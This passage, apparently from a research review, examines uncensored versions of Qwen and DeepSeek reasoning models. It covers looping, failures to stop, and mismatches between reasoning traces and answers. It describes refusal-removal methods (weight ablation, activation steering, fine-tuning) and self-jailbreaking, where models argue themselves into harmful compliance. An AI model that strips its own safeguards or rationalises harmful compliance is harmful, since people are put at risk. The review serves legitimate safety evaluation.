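The 44.8% figure would fit 179 of the 400 HarmBench requests, although the summary doesn't name the test. With thinking on, the original Qwen3.8-27B may not finish nearly all its responses to harmful requests, even though refusals are short. *Qwen3.8 27B Abliterated*, which documents one edited version, reports that the original refused 387 of 393 HarmBench requests with thinking off but only 83 with thinking on, counting refusals by keyword. Either the original complied far more often after reasoning, which would make its responses longer, or some of its responses ended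 before a refusal appeared. Both possibilities make it less safe to assume that the original's rate of unfinished responses is near zero.

Daily News concludes that small, targeted edits preserve reasoning better than broad ones. The version with 841 changed tensors fits that conclusion, but Gemma 4 12B left 24% of its mathematics problems unfinished after the edit that changed only 12 tensors.

A low count from a maker is also hard to interpret. Another model page, *Qwen3.8 27B Abliterated*, reports no "degenerate / broken generations" from either the original model or the edited one. Many makers don't test both. But a trace that still made sense when it reached the token limit might not have counted as broken.

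### Why a model may fail to stop

The marker that closes the trace is one of many possible tokens, and Moonglade points out that nothing guarantees the model will ever produce it.

Repetition makes the marker less likely. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and a phrase that has appeared five times is a strong pattern. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 20% chance of leaving a loop after the first repetition. If the chance stayed at 20%, only about 1% of loops would last beyond 20 repetitions. If it halved each time, about 65% of loops would never end. This illustrates why a loop that has lasted for a while rarely ends without outside intervention.

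Greedy decoding makes escape even harder, because it turns a 20% chance of leaving the loop into no chance. Pipis and colleagues saw most loops disappear with more random sampling. For general tasks in thinking mode, Qwen recommends running Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of every token the model has already used. At that temperature, the penalty multiplies a used token's odds against an unused one by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. The closing marker is still unused while the model is thinking, so the penalty should favor it too.

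For precise coding tasks, however, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no presence penalty, presumably because code has to reuse the same tokens. That leaves less protection against loops on a test like LiveCodeBench. Changing the settings doesn't always help. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user tried many combinations of settings on another unmodified Qwen model, but it still began to repeat itself at around 30,000 tokens of context, sometimes calling the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times.

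Low-precision weights are a third possible cause. Moonglade argues that compressing weights to three or four bits makes the model worse at producing the closing marker at the right moment, but gives no measurements. Migdał's tests of unmodified Qwen3.8-27B suggest that four-bit compression does little harm. The 4-bit version matched the full-precision model on GPQA Diamond, an instruction-following test and 89 agentic programming tasks. On tasks that both solved, the 2-bit version wrote about a quarter more tokens than the full-precision model. The best 1-bit version scored around chance on GPQA Diamond, and longer reasoning made its results worse.

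The token comparison covers only solved tasks, so it leaves out most loops. But if the 4-bit version had looped much more often, its scores would probably have dropped. The user who reported 55,000 tokens was running the weights at 16 bits, so low precision isn't necessary for very long traces. AEON-7 and DreamFast disagreed about whether an uncensored version tolerates compression as well as the original, but Migdał tested no uncensored versions.

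Some people blame the released weights themselves. In another thread on Qwen's page, a user claimed that eight tensors in Qwen3.8-27B have the wrong scale and that this keeps the model from stopping. The user's example was a 137-token trace on a simple question about a car wash, but others in the thread considered that short. One had run the model for a day at the highest effort without loops and suspected a faulty setup. A later commenter said that independent work had confirmed the unusual scales. But unusual scales aren't evidence of looping, and the thread has no loop counts from before and after a repair. If the claim is right, every uncensored version made from these weights starts with the same fault.

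The last explanation is that an edit might make the model less likely to produce the end-of-text token, which ends the whole response. A separate token closes the trace, and a model could have trouble producing either.

### Does training on complete answers restore stopping?

jenerallee78 uncensored Qwen3.8-27B by fine-tuning it on complete answers, each with an end-of-text token. The model's page claims that this training preserves stopping, while versions made by editing the weights directly ramble on. The measurements behind the claim are unusually detailed. They compare the original, the fine-tuned version and five weight edits, all with thinking off, greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how often each model ended its response within that limit.

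| Model | Harmful requests it answered | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 33% |
| Five weight edits | 19–43% | 36–39% |
| Fine-tuned version | 91% | 97% |

The harmful requests came from a set of 100. Counting only answered requests is sensible, because the original finished in time in 92% of all cases mainly by giving 81 short refusals. But this leaves only 14 answers from the original, nine of which finished in time. If each edited version answered about 90 requests, as the two with published counts did, four of the five have completion rates below the original's by more than twice the standard error. The fifth, at 43%, could differ by chance.

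The 14 requests that the original model was willing to answer are also unlikely to be typical. They may have been milder or needed shorter answers. Comparing all the models on only those requests would be fairer, but a clear result would require many more such requests.

The edits may not have damaged the models' ability to stop. The edited models may simply have written answers of their usual length to harmful requests that the original would have refused in a few lines. On harmless requests, the original reached the 1,024-token limit two-thirds of the time, and the weight-edited models did about the same. With 36 requests per model, the gap between 33% and 39% is two responses. So an edited model answering a harmful request stops about as often as the original does on a harmless one. A response cut off at the limit could be a long answer or a rambling one. Rerunning the responses at 4,096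 tokens would show how many were about to end.

A second measurement suggests that the end signal remained intact. jenerallee78 gave the models text that had already reached its natural conclusion and recorded the probability of the end-of-text token. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 for the original, the fine-tuned version and four of the weight edits. The fifth did not run properly in this test. The four edited models therefore still predicted the end of a finished text. If they do ramble, it is more likely because their own text doesn't reach a conclusion.

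The signal did weaken at the end of refusals, where the probability fell from 0.85 in the original model to between 0.57 and 0.77 in the uncensored models. The fine-tuned version was at 0.58, so training on complete answers didn't prevent this drop. Each average is from only 8 to 12 prompts.

"Restores" is also inaccurate because, on harmless requests, the fine-tuned version stopped 97% of the time and the original 33%. The median response was 707 tokens, and when asked for at least 2,000 words, the model wrote only about 1,530 tokens. jenerallee78 acknowledges the shift toward brevity and attributes it to the training answers. A model that writes less will reach any fixed limit less often, whether or not it has become better at ending its responses at the right point.

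With thinking on, the advantage mostly disappears. The fine-tuned version failed to finish 61 of 100 harmful requests within 2,048 tokens. According to the judge model, 63 responses complied in substance, but 29 of those had completed their content and kept generating until the limit. Only 54% of the compliant responses stopped in time, compared with 91% with thinking off. Some of the difference must come from the tokens spent on reasoning. jenerallee78 reports no thinking-mode results for the original or the weight edits, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuning helped, hurt or made no difference to the trace.

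The evidence supports only a narrow version of the claim, that fine-tuning on complete answers made this model end its responses sooner when it wasn't thinking. It doesn't establish that weight edits break stopping, or that such training would cure loops in a reasoning trace. The evidence also comes from a single fine-tuned model, tested by the person who made it. Giving the same training to one of the weight-edited versions would test more directly whether the training repairs anything. Training the original model on equally short answers to harmless requests would show how much of the effect comes from the shortness of the answers.

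### A comparison that would isolate the edit

None of these sources provides loop rates for an original Qwen 27B model and its uncensored version on identical reasoning tasks. A simple experiment would run both models with the same prompts, conversation template, weight precision and token budget, using the sampling settings that Qwen recommends. A second run with greedy decoding would show how much the result depends on sampling.

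The prompts should mostly be harmless mathematics and programming problems that make both models reason at length, and harmful requests should be counted separately. The token budget should be large enough that the original model nearly always finishes. Based on traces users have reported, 8,192 tokens is too few for Qwen3.8-27B at its default effort, and hard coding tasks may need more than 55,000.

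A tester needs more responses to detect a smaller effect. If the original model failed to finish 17.4% of the time and the edited version 44.8%, about 40 responses from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 17.4% to 22.4% would take about 1,000 from each. Several responses to one prompt provide less evidence than the same number spread across different prompts, because a prompt that causes one loop is likely to cause another.

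Each unfinished trace then needs a check for repeated text, with the same check applied to finished traces.

A further run with a limit on trace length could distinguish a failure to stop from a failure to reason. Some programs, including the widely used vLLM, can force the closing marker when a trace reaches a set number of tokens, after which the model writes its answer. Moonglade describes how vLLM does this. If the edited model solved as many problems as the original under the same limit, the edit would mainly have damaged its ability to stop. If it solved fewer, the edit had probably also damaged its reasoning before the cutoff.

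## DeepSeek-R1 distilled models: when the reasoning and the answer disagree

A reasoning trace can finish normally and still conflict with the answer that follows. The model may comply after a trace that contains reasons to refuse, or refuse after a trace that contains a plan for a compliant answer.

A refusing trace followed by a complying answer has two main explanations. Uncensoring may change the answer more than the trace. Or the trace may describe the request as harmful early on and then give reasons to comply, which also happens in models that haven't been uncensored.

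### Refusal in the activations and in the text

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests, all of which the unmodified model refused. They then changed its activations while it ran to try to turn refusals into compliance, without changing its weights. In some runs they kept the original reasoning trace and let the model write only a new answer. In others they removed the trace, or let the model write a new one with its activations changed. Finally, they gave the rewritten trace to the model without changing its activations.

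| Trace | Activations changed? | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% or 43%, for two versions of the change |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under the change | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under the change | No | 48% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations they targeted and the text of the trace each carry part of the refusal. Changing the activations reversed 39% of refusals with the original trace in place, and removing the trace raised that share to 70%. The rewritten trace also differed in effectiveness depending on whether the activations were changed. The text itself acts through activations, since the model computes them from what it reads, so the original trace can restore some of the refusal signal that the change suppresses.

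The two parts also seem to reinforce each other. Changing the activations alone reversed 39 refusals, and the rewritten trace alone reversed 48. Those add up to at most 87 different requests, but the two together reversed 94, so at least seven requests needed both. The differences between 39%, 70% and 94% are each more than four times their standard error. The difference between 39% and 48% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which part has the larger effect.

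The exact percentages are less certain. On 50 hand-labeled responses, the automatic classifier was right 86% of the time and labeled 16% of refusals as compliance. If it made errors at the same rate in the experiment, the true figures would be about 32% instead of 39%, and about 75% instead of 70%. The 39% and 43% are also probably somewhat too high because they are the best results from several settings.

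A more serious gap is the lack of a control for ordinary variation between traces. The requests were chosen because the unmodified model refused them, and greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so that model's compliance rate stays at zero. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that different traces from this model can lead to opposite outcomes on the same request, so a rewritten trace might reverse a refusal partly because it is a different trace. Sampling new traces without changing the activations would show how often a new trace alone reverses a refusal.

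Yang and colleagues noticed that the original traces emphasized ethical objections and the rewritten ones left them out, but they did not check this across all the samples. Replacing the whole trace shows that its text affects the answer, but not that the objections caused the refusals, because nobody removed only the objections and let the model answer again. The experiment also covers only one model.

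### Why 39% is not a mismatch rate

In some of the original traces, the model did not argue for refusal, so the 39% to 43% is not the share of cases in which it argued for refusal and then complied. In one published example, the unmodified model refused even though its trace was mostly a plan for carrying out the request, with only a brief mention of the law. Once the activations changed, the model complied, so its answer matched the trace better than before. In another example, the answer that counted as compliance named some general methods but also called the request illegal and recommended studying defense instead.

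Keeping the original trace is also artificial. An uncensored model writes its own trace, so it is closer to the runs in which the model rewrote the trace and 94% of refusals were reversed. If a permanent edit works similarly, the model should usually plan an answer in its trace and then give that answer. Mismatches would be the exception, occurring when the edit changes the answer but leaves much of the caution in the trace.

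The result without a trace also lacks a baseline, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unmodified model complies when it has no trace. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same unmodified model on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. Its responses were safe 46.6% of the time with a trace and 99.7% without one, which suggests that it rarely complies without a trace. Some of this difference is automatic, because they judged the trace together with the answer and an empty trace cannot contain anything harmful.

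In that test, the trace seems to make the model less safe, while in Yang and colleagues' experiment it supports refusal. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused, which favors traces that lead to refusal.

### Mismatches in unmodified models

Jiang and colleagues also judged traces and answers separately across the DeepSeek-R1 family. On StrongREJECT, 1.7% of responses had a safe trace and an unsafe answer, while 22.4% had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. On a second set of requests, disguised to get past safety training, the figures were 6.5% and 8.1%.

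These rates are only a rough baseline for uncensored models. A safe trace may contain no argument for refusal, and an unsafe trace may contain harmful details but still end with the conclusion that the model should refuse. The automatic judge also disagreed with human labels on about 12% of a test sample, so the 1.7% could be mostly errors.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) found the same imbalance in DeepSeek-R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distilled version. On all four test sets, both models' traces were safe less often than their answers, by 2.1 to 14.3 percentage points. In some traces, the model worked through a harmful request and recognized the problem only at the end. In others, it switched to a harmless version of the task but mentioned related information along the way. Zhou and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which R1 recognizes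 a danger in its trace but carries out the request anyway, though they don't count how often this happens.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) offers an explanation for such cases that doesn't involve uncensoring. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse, and applied it to each token of the trace. In the distilled DeepSeek models, the estimate stayed high for most of the trace and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, around the marker that closes it. Qwen3 in thinking mode showed little or no fall. They traced the fall to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off some of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

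The high score may reflect a dangerous topic rather than an intention to refuse, because the classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones. The fall at the end is harder to explain this way, since better-aligned models show little or no fall there.

The late fall in the signal that Yin and colleagues measured also seems to conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentence of a distilled model's trace often determines whether the model refuses. Both can be true if the first sentence makes one outcome likely and the signal changes only just before the answer begins.

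### When the model argues itself into complying

Yong and Bach (2025) offer the second main explanation in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They studied nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Developers had trained these models to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming, without trying to remove their refusals.

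On 313 StrongREJECT requests, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers after training, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence that justified complying despite the harm. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. More than 85% of these traces also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

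Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to identify the justifying sentences and checked its labels against 250 traces they had annotated by hand. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged as containing such a sentence, 93.9% did contain one, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that did.

The rates of harmful answers depend on a low threshold, which counted even a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one nontrivial detail. Yong and Bach also limited traces to 500 tokens. Zhou and colleagues observed that some DeepSeek traces recognize the problem only at the end, so this limit could have cut off reasoning that would have led to a refusal.

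To test whether the justifying sentences mattered, Yong and Bach used 102 hand-annotated cases from s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. They measured two internal signals, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the model judged the request. They then kept each trace up to the justifying sentence and had the model write a different sentence in its place.

| Sentence | Change in compliance signal | Change in perceived harm |
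|---|---|---|
| Justifies complying | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The justifying sentences changed the model's internal state, but this comparison doesn't show whether they changed the answer, because Yong and Bach don't report the answers that followed the replacements. In a separate experiment, they artificially raised the perceived-harm signal after the justifying sentence, and the model refused more often. That links the signal to the answer, although a large enough increase might cause refusals whatever the trace contained.

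Justifying compliance in the trace may not be enough to make a model comply. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still followed a trace that justified complying. The retraining had made the model less compliant overall, so the same kind of argument no longer had the same effect.

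The explanation fits s1.1 better than the distilled DeepSeek models. Yong and Bach found none of the common justifying phrases in s1.1's training data, so the model did not simply copy them. The distilled DeepSeek models were trained on R1's outputs and could have copied such arguments from there. Jiang and colleagues also list the base version of Llama 3.1, not the chat version, as the starting point for the 8-billion-parameter model. If that is correct, the model had little safety training to lose, and most of its refusals probably came from R1 too.

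### Telling the explanations apart

If uncensoring mainly changes the answer, the trace should support refusal through its last sentence, and compliance should begin only in the answer. If the reasoning instead leads the model to comply, the change should happen inside the trace. Early sentences would describe the request as harmful, later ones would justify complying, and the end of the trace would match the answer.

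In the second pattern, the trace contains refusal language, so a program that searches the whole trace for it would wrongly report a conflict with the answer. Classifying the trace's conclusion separately would avoid this error. Phrase lists are a poor tool even for classifying the conclusion, since the one that Yang and colleagues tried on this model's responses recognized only 36% of refusals.

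Even when the reasoning supports refusal to the end and the model then complies, uncensoring may not have caused the mismatch. The late fall in refusal that Yin and colleagues found would produce the same text in an unmodified model. Isolating the effect of uncensoring therefore requires comparing how often mismatches occur in the edited and original models on the same requests. None of these studies makes that comparison for a permanently edited distilled model, although counts of mismatches exist for Qwen3.

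Exchanging traces between the original and edited models would give more information. Each model would write a trace for every request, then answer from each of the two traces separately. If the edited model complied when given a trace from the original that supported refusal, the edit must affect the answer directly. If the original model complied when given the edited model's trace, that trace must contribute to the compliance. Separating these effects from ordinary variation would require several sampled answers per trace.

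### Missing thinking markers

There may not always be a separate trace to compare with the answer. In the release note for *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-abliterated*, an edited version from early 2025, huihui-ai warns that the opening thinking marker may not appear or that the model may still refuse. The developer calls the edit a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and doesn't say how often either problem occurs or whether the original model behaves the same way.

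A missing marker is a fault in the output if the model skipped its reasoning or wrote it without the marker. In the second case the reasoning is still there, but software could display it as part of the answer. The opening marker can also be missing when the model reasons normally, because the conversation template may already supply it in the prompt.

If the edited model skips its reasoning, the two problems in the note could be related. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, changing the activations reversed 94% of refusals when the model wrote a new trace but 70% when it had none. An edited model without a trace might likewise refuse more often than one that reasons first. Testing this would require running the original and edited models with the same template and counting missing markers, empty traces and refusals separately.

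### Reading a trace to learn why a model acted

People read traces partly to learn why a model refused or complied, and partly to catch a harmful answer before it appears. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how well the second use works in unmodified models. The researchers gave people and programs a harmful request and the model's trace, and asked them to predict whether the answer would be safe. They compared these predictions with those of a simple classifier that used the model's activations instead of the text.

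The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 and the human readers, who were seven graduate students in computer science. Readers who had first studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who had not. The readers' comments in interviews suggested that they had relied on superficial cues such as trace length. The comparison with people used only 60 test examples, all from models without additional safety training.

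Activations had a smaller advantage over text in the distilled DeepSeek models. Chan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted safe answers that were safe with the share of safe answers the method found. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the activation classifier scored 58.0 and the best text classifier 52.4, compared with 25.9 for guessing. On a second measure, which considers every possible cutoff for calling an answer safe, the text classifier did better, at 61.1 against 54.2. So the traces contain useful information about what the model will do, but not enough to predict it reliably.

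Predicting an answer is also easier than explaining it. A trace can influence the answer even when its stated reasons don't. In a distilled model, small differences in opening wording can decide the outcome, and someone reading for arguments would probably overlook them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function".

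A refusal in the trace followed by a complying answer is therefore weak evidence that the model weighed the objections and overruled them. The objections may be wording copied from R1 that had little effect on the answer, or they may have had an effect that the uncensoring edit canceled. To test whether an objection affected the answer, a researcher has to remove or replace it, let the model continue from that point several times, and see whether the answers change.

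## Qwen3: thinking and non-thinking modes in one model

The distilled DeepSeek models normally reason before they answer. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, can also answer without reasoning first. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an edit that removes refusals in one mode also affects the other. Evaluators can also easily make the mistake of testing the original model in one mode and the edited version in the other.

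### How Qwen3 learned two modes

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining for the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The developers first fine-tuned each model on long reasoning traces from an earlier reasoning model. They removed traces that had heavy repetition, conflicted with the answer or switched languages inappropriately, all faults that people now report in uncensored models. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.

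The third stage added non-thinking mode. The developers fine-tuned the reasoning model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and a flag in the request, /think or /no_think, indicated which kind of response to give. Examples without reasoning had an empty trace, with the closing marker right after the opening marker. Some of the thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations the flags changed at random, and the model learned to follow the latest one.

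The fourth stage was more reinforcement learning, on over 20 kinds of task. It rewarded the model for following the flags and for placing the markers correctly, among other things. The table shows how Qwen3-32B changed over the last two stages.

| Test of Qwen3-32B | After reasoning training | After adding non-thinking mode | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, thinking | 83.8% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
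| LiveCodeBench, thinking | 68.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| AIME 2024, non-thinking | – | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen's test of mode switching | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |

The model became reliable at switching modes only in the last stage of training. Fine-tuning the released model to remove refusals comes after that stage and does not necessarily reward correct switching.

Alibaba's own training lowered Qwen3's thinking-mode scores on hard problems by two or three points. The developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized abilities, and they accepted the loss. A similar drop after a hobbyist's fine-tuning may therefore have nothing to do with removing refusals.

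The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 30B-A3B model learned both modes by distillation instead of going through these four stages. Each model first trained on a larger Qwen3 model's responses in both modes. It then generated its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the larger model's.

The developers list coding, mathematics, translation, role-playing and other tasks among the non-thinking examples. They don't mention refusals, so it is unclear whether the model learned to refuse separately in each mode or learned it in one mode and generalized to the other.

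### Switches and the thinking budget

Qwen's *Quickstart* describes two ways to turn thinking off. The flags are a soft switch because they work only if the model follows them. The hard switch is a setting in the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. When the hard switch turns thinking off, the template inserts the empty trace, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, so the model starts with the answer. With thinking on, the template ends before the trace, and the model writes the opening marker.

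Qwen3 also supports a thinking budget. When a trace reaches the user's chosen length, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and that the model must now give its solution, followed by the closing marker. The model then answers from the reasoning it has completed. *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that the developers never trained this ability directly and that it emerged once the model had learned both modes.

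A thinking budget makes loops harder to count, because a model that repeats itself until the cutoff still gives an answer. An edited version could therefore loop much more often than the original without leaving any unfinished traces. Testers who use a budget should record how often it cuts off a trace.

Some unmodified Qwen models need such a limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never closed their traces on a sizable fraction of prompts, so the testers forced the traces to end at about 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models lacked reinforcement learning on their own outputs. That fits Qwen3-4B's training by distillation, although the second step of distillation also used text the model had written. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably, so a small uncensored Qwen model that keeps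 thinking may have had the problem before it was uncensored.

Qwen also warns users not to run Qwen3 with greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can cause endless repetition.

### Separate models, then combined ones again

In July 2025, Qwen announced that "Instruct-only and Thinking-only models are coming back", citing input from users and further research. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) called the split a reversal of the April design.

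Qwen reports that the largest July Instruct model scored 70.3% on AIME 2025, up from 24.7% for the April model with thinking off. It reports 92.3% for the Thinking model, up from 81.5% for the April model with thinking on. The July models also had further training, so these gains don't show that combining the modes had held the April model back.

The Instruct model's gain may also come partly from reasoning in its answers. Qwen advises asking the model to reason step by step on mathematics problems and suggests allowing 16,384 tokens for most queries. A model can therefore reason at length without writing a trace. An uncensoring edit could damage that reasoning too, and a check that looks for faults only between the thinking markers would miss the damage.

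The split makes uncensoring simpler in one respect, since each model has only one mode to edit and test. But Qwen says the Instruct model no longer supports the April thinking switch, so an old script that tries to compare modes by changing that setting would test non-thinking mode twice. Qwen also says it is normal for the Thinking model's output to contain only the closing marker, because its template already contains the opening one. This is an example of the harmless missing marker mentioned earlier.

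Qwen3.5 put both modes back into one model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, the model thinks by default and no longer supports the /think and /no_think flags, so users have to switch modes through a setting instead. Qwen kept the combined design for Qwen3.8-27B, which also thinks by default and lets users turn thinking off for individual requests.

Qwen3.8-27B keeps earlier reasoning traces in the conversation by default, whereas Qwen advised users of the July Thinking model to leave them out. If an edit damages one trace, the damaged text stays in the model's input and could affect its later responses. Tests that ask only one question at a time can't detect this effect.

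### Why one edit may not suit both modes

With thinking off, Qwen3 works much like an ordinary chat model. The template includes an empty reasoning trace, so the first token the model generates begins the answer and often determines whether it refuses. With thinking on, the first token is almost always the opening `<think>` tag, whatever the request, and whether the model refuses may be determined only later.

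A refusal direction calculated from the end of the prompt therefore depends on the mode. In non-thinking mode, the model is about to choose the first words of an answer, while in thinking mode it is about to write a fixed marker. The two directions may differ, so removing one could leave part of the other in place, and the model could comply in one mode but still refuse in the other. Removing both would delete more of the activations and increase the risk of damaging anything else that overlaps with those directions.

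A model can refuse far more often in one mode than in the other. In the keyword count described earlier, the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B refused only about a fifth as often with thinking on as with thinking off, so a developer who tested only in thinking mode would see far fewer refusals to remove. Ri and colleagues found smaller differences between the modes in other models.

An edit fitted and checked only with thinking off could also damage the traces without the developer noticing.

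### Labonne's notes on six sizes of Qwen3

*Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, by the developer Maxime Labonne (mlabonne), describes attempts at refusal ablation on Qwen3 models of different sizes. The page for the 14B version lists six models, from 0.6B to 30B-A3B. Labonne found that no single approach worked for all of them and that "the reasoning mode interfered with non-reasoning refusals". He calls the models "fairly experimental" and warns that they might not turn out as well as expected.

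These six are the Qwen3 models that Alibaba trained by distillation instead of the four-stage process, so that difference in training can't explain why they needed different treatment from one another. Their structure is a more likely reason. The two smallest have 28 layers and the 30B-A3B model has 48. The 30B-A3B model also sends each token through only 8 of the 128 subnetworks in a layer, whereas the other five use the whole layer for every token.

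Labonne doesn't explain how the two modes interfered with each other. Edits that removed refusals with thinking on may have left them in place with thinking off, or a direction calculated from a mixture of both modes may have suited neither. The notes contain no refusal counts by mode and no benchmark scores, so they support the idea that having two modes makes uncensoring harder, but don't show how much harder or whether the reasoning suffered.

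### Can fine-tuning teach a model to skip thinking?

Fine-tuning carries a different risk, because training on answers without reasoning traces could change whether Qwen3 thinks as well as what it says. Whether Qwen3 thinks depends on the marker at the start of its response, and Qi and colleagues found that a short run of fine-tuning changes the first few tokens the most.

The effect would depend largely on the format of the examples. If each one includes the empty trace as part of the prompt, as the template does with thinking off, the model trains in non-thinking mode and its thinking mode may change little. If the examples use the thinking prompt but go straight to the answer, the model is trained to leave out the opening marker. If the model has to write the empty trace itself after a thinking prompt, it may learn to open a trace and close it immediately.

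Scores for the unmodified Qwen3-8B in *Qwen3 Technical Report* suggest how much a model could lose this way.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 20.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.0% | 39.3% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 87.4% |

If a fine-tuned version skipped thinking on a random fifth of AIME 2025 problems and otherwise worked as before, its expected score would be 0.8 × 67.3 + 0.2 × 20.9 = 58.0%, a relative loss of about 14%. That is within the range of losses Yamaguchi and colleagues typically found after refusal ablation, so you can't tell from the score alone whether a model reasons badly or sometimes doesn't reason. Counting empty traces would distinguish the two cases.

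When Alibaba's developers added non-thinking examples, they also had the reasoning model write new traces for problems it had already seen, and trained it on those too. They say this was to keep the extra fine-tuning from compromising its performance. They don't report a version trained without the traces, so how much the traces helped is unknown. The small losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench occurred even with the traces included.

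A controlled test would train three copies of one hybrid thinking model on the same questions and answers. The first copy's training data would include the model's own traces, the second's would have empty traces in the prompt, and the third's would have no traces. All three would then get new math problems with thinking on, and the tester would count how often each wrote a trace. Harmless examples would be enough, because the test is about the format of the training data. Repeating the test with thinking off would show whether the copy trained on traces had started to reason in that mode too.

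### DuoNeural's counts of safety reasoning before compliance

In June 2026, DuoNeural, which publishes modified models on Hugging Face, reported that ablated Qwen3 models still produced safety reasoning in their traces but complied in their answers. DuoNeural's *Qwen3-14B Abliterated* (2026) gives the figures for three model sizes, and the table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from them.

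| Model | Mismatches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6–79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |

DuoNeural concludes that mismatches become more common as models grow, but the samples are far too small to show this. The 4B model had mismatches in one of three requests, and the 14B model in four of five. If size made no difference and the five mismatches fell at random among the eight requests, the 4B model would have at most one about 29% of the time. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 33% and 80% would take about 20 different requests per model.

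The sets of requests differed too. DuoNeural says that all three models refused a request involving manipulation. But DuoNeural's *Qwen3-8B Abliterated* (2026) reports that the unmodified 4B model complied with all three of its requests, so the manipulation request was probably not among them. DuoNeural claims that the 8B model had stronger safety training because it complied with only four of five requests. The difference in requests weakens that claim, since the one the 8B model refused was the manipulation request.

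A bigger problem is that DuoNeural doesn't report how often the original model wrote safety reasoning before complying. The 8B and 14B models each complied with four of five requests both before and after the edit. The 8B model refused the same request both times, so the edit didn't turn any refusal into an answer. DuoNeural nevertheless writes that ablation "severs only the output gate" while safety reasoning survives in the trace. The original model already answered these four requests, and it may have written the same safety reasoning first.

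Models that nobody has deliberately uncensored are known to do this, including those in which Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking.

DuoNeural's definition of a mismatch also seems loose. In the example on the 8B page, the trace contains a warning that a hacking technique could be illegal without permission and a plan to make sure the user understands the risks. It contains no argument for refusal, and the answer complies with caveats, roughly following the plan. If the other cases are similar, possibly none of the mismatches involve an argument for refusal followed by a compliant answer.

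### A KL divergence that is almost zero

DuoNeural reports a KL divergence of 0.00000016 for the 8B model and 0.00000015 for the 14B model, and rates both as excellent. The lowest value among the three chat models that Young benchmarked in 2025 was 0.043, about 270,000 times larger than DuoNeural's figure for the 8B model.

DuoNeural measured only the first token of the response and doesn't say whether thinking was on. If it was off, the first token was part of the answer, and a value this low would mean the edit had almost no effect on how answers begin, which would fit the unchanged compliance.

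If thinking was on, the first token is nearly always the opening marker, so almost any edit that preserved this pattern would produce a tiny divergence. Suppose the original model writes the marker 99.99% of the time and the edited model writes it 99.9% of the time, with the remaining probability spread over other tokens in the same proportions. The edited model would skip the marker ten times as often, but the divergence would be only about 0.0007.

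The calculation may also contain an error. DuoNeural says it covered the "full vocab" of 131,072 tokens, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a vocabulary of 151,669. The closing thinking marker is token number 151,668, and the opening marker is presumably next to it, so a calculation over only the first 131,072 tokens would leave out both. With thinking on, it would leave out the token that has almost all the probability, and the result could be close to zero for that reason alone. DuoNeural may instead have copied the wrong number into the description.

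Either way, the divergence can't show that the edit preserved the trace. Running the original and edited models several times on the same requests with thinking on would show whether the edit changed how often mismatches occur.

### When the default mode changes the result

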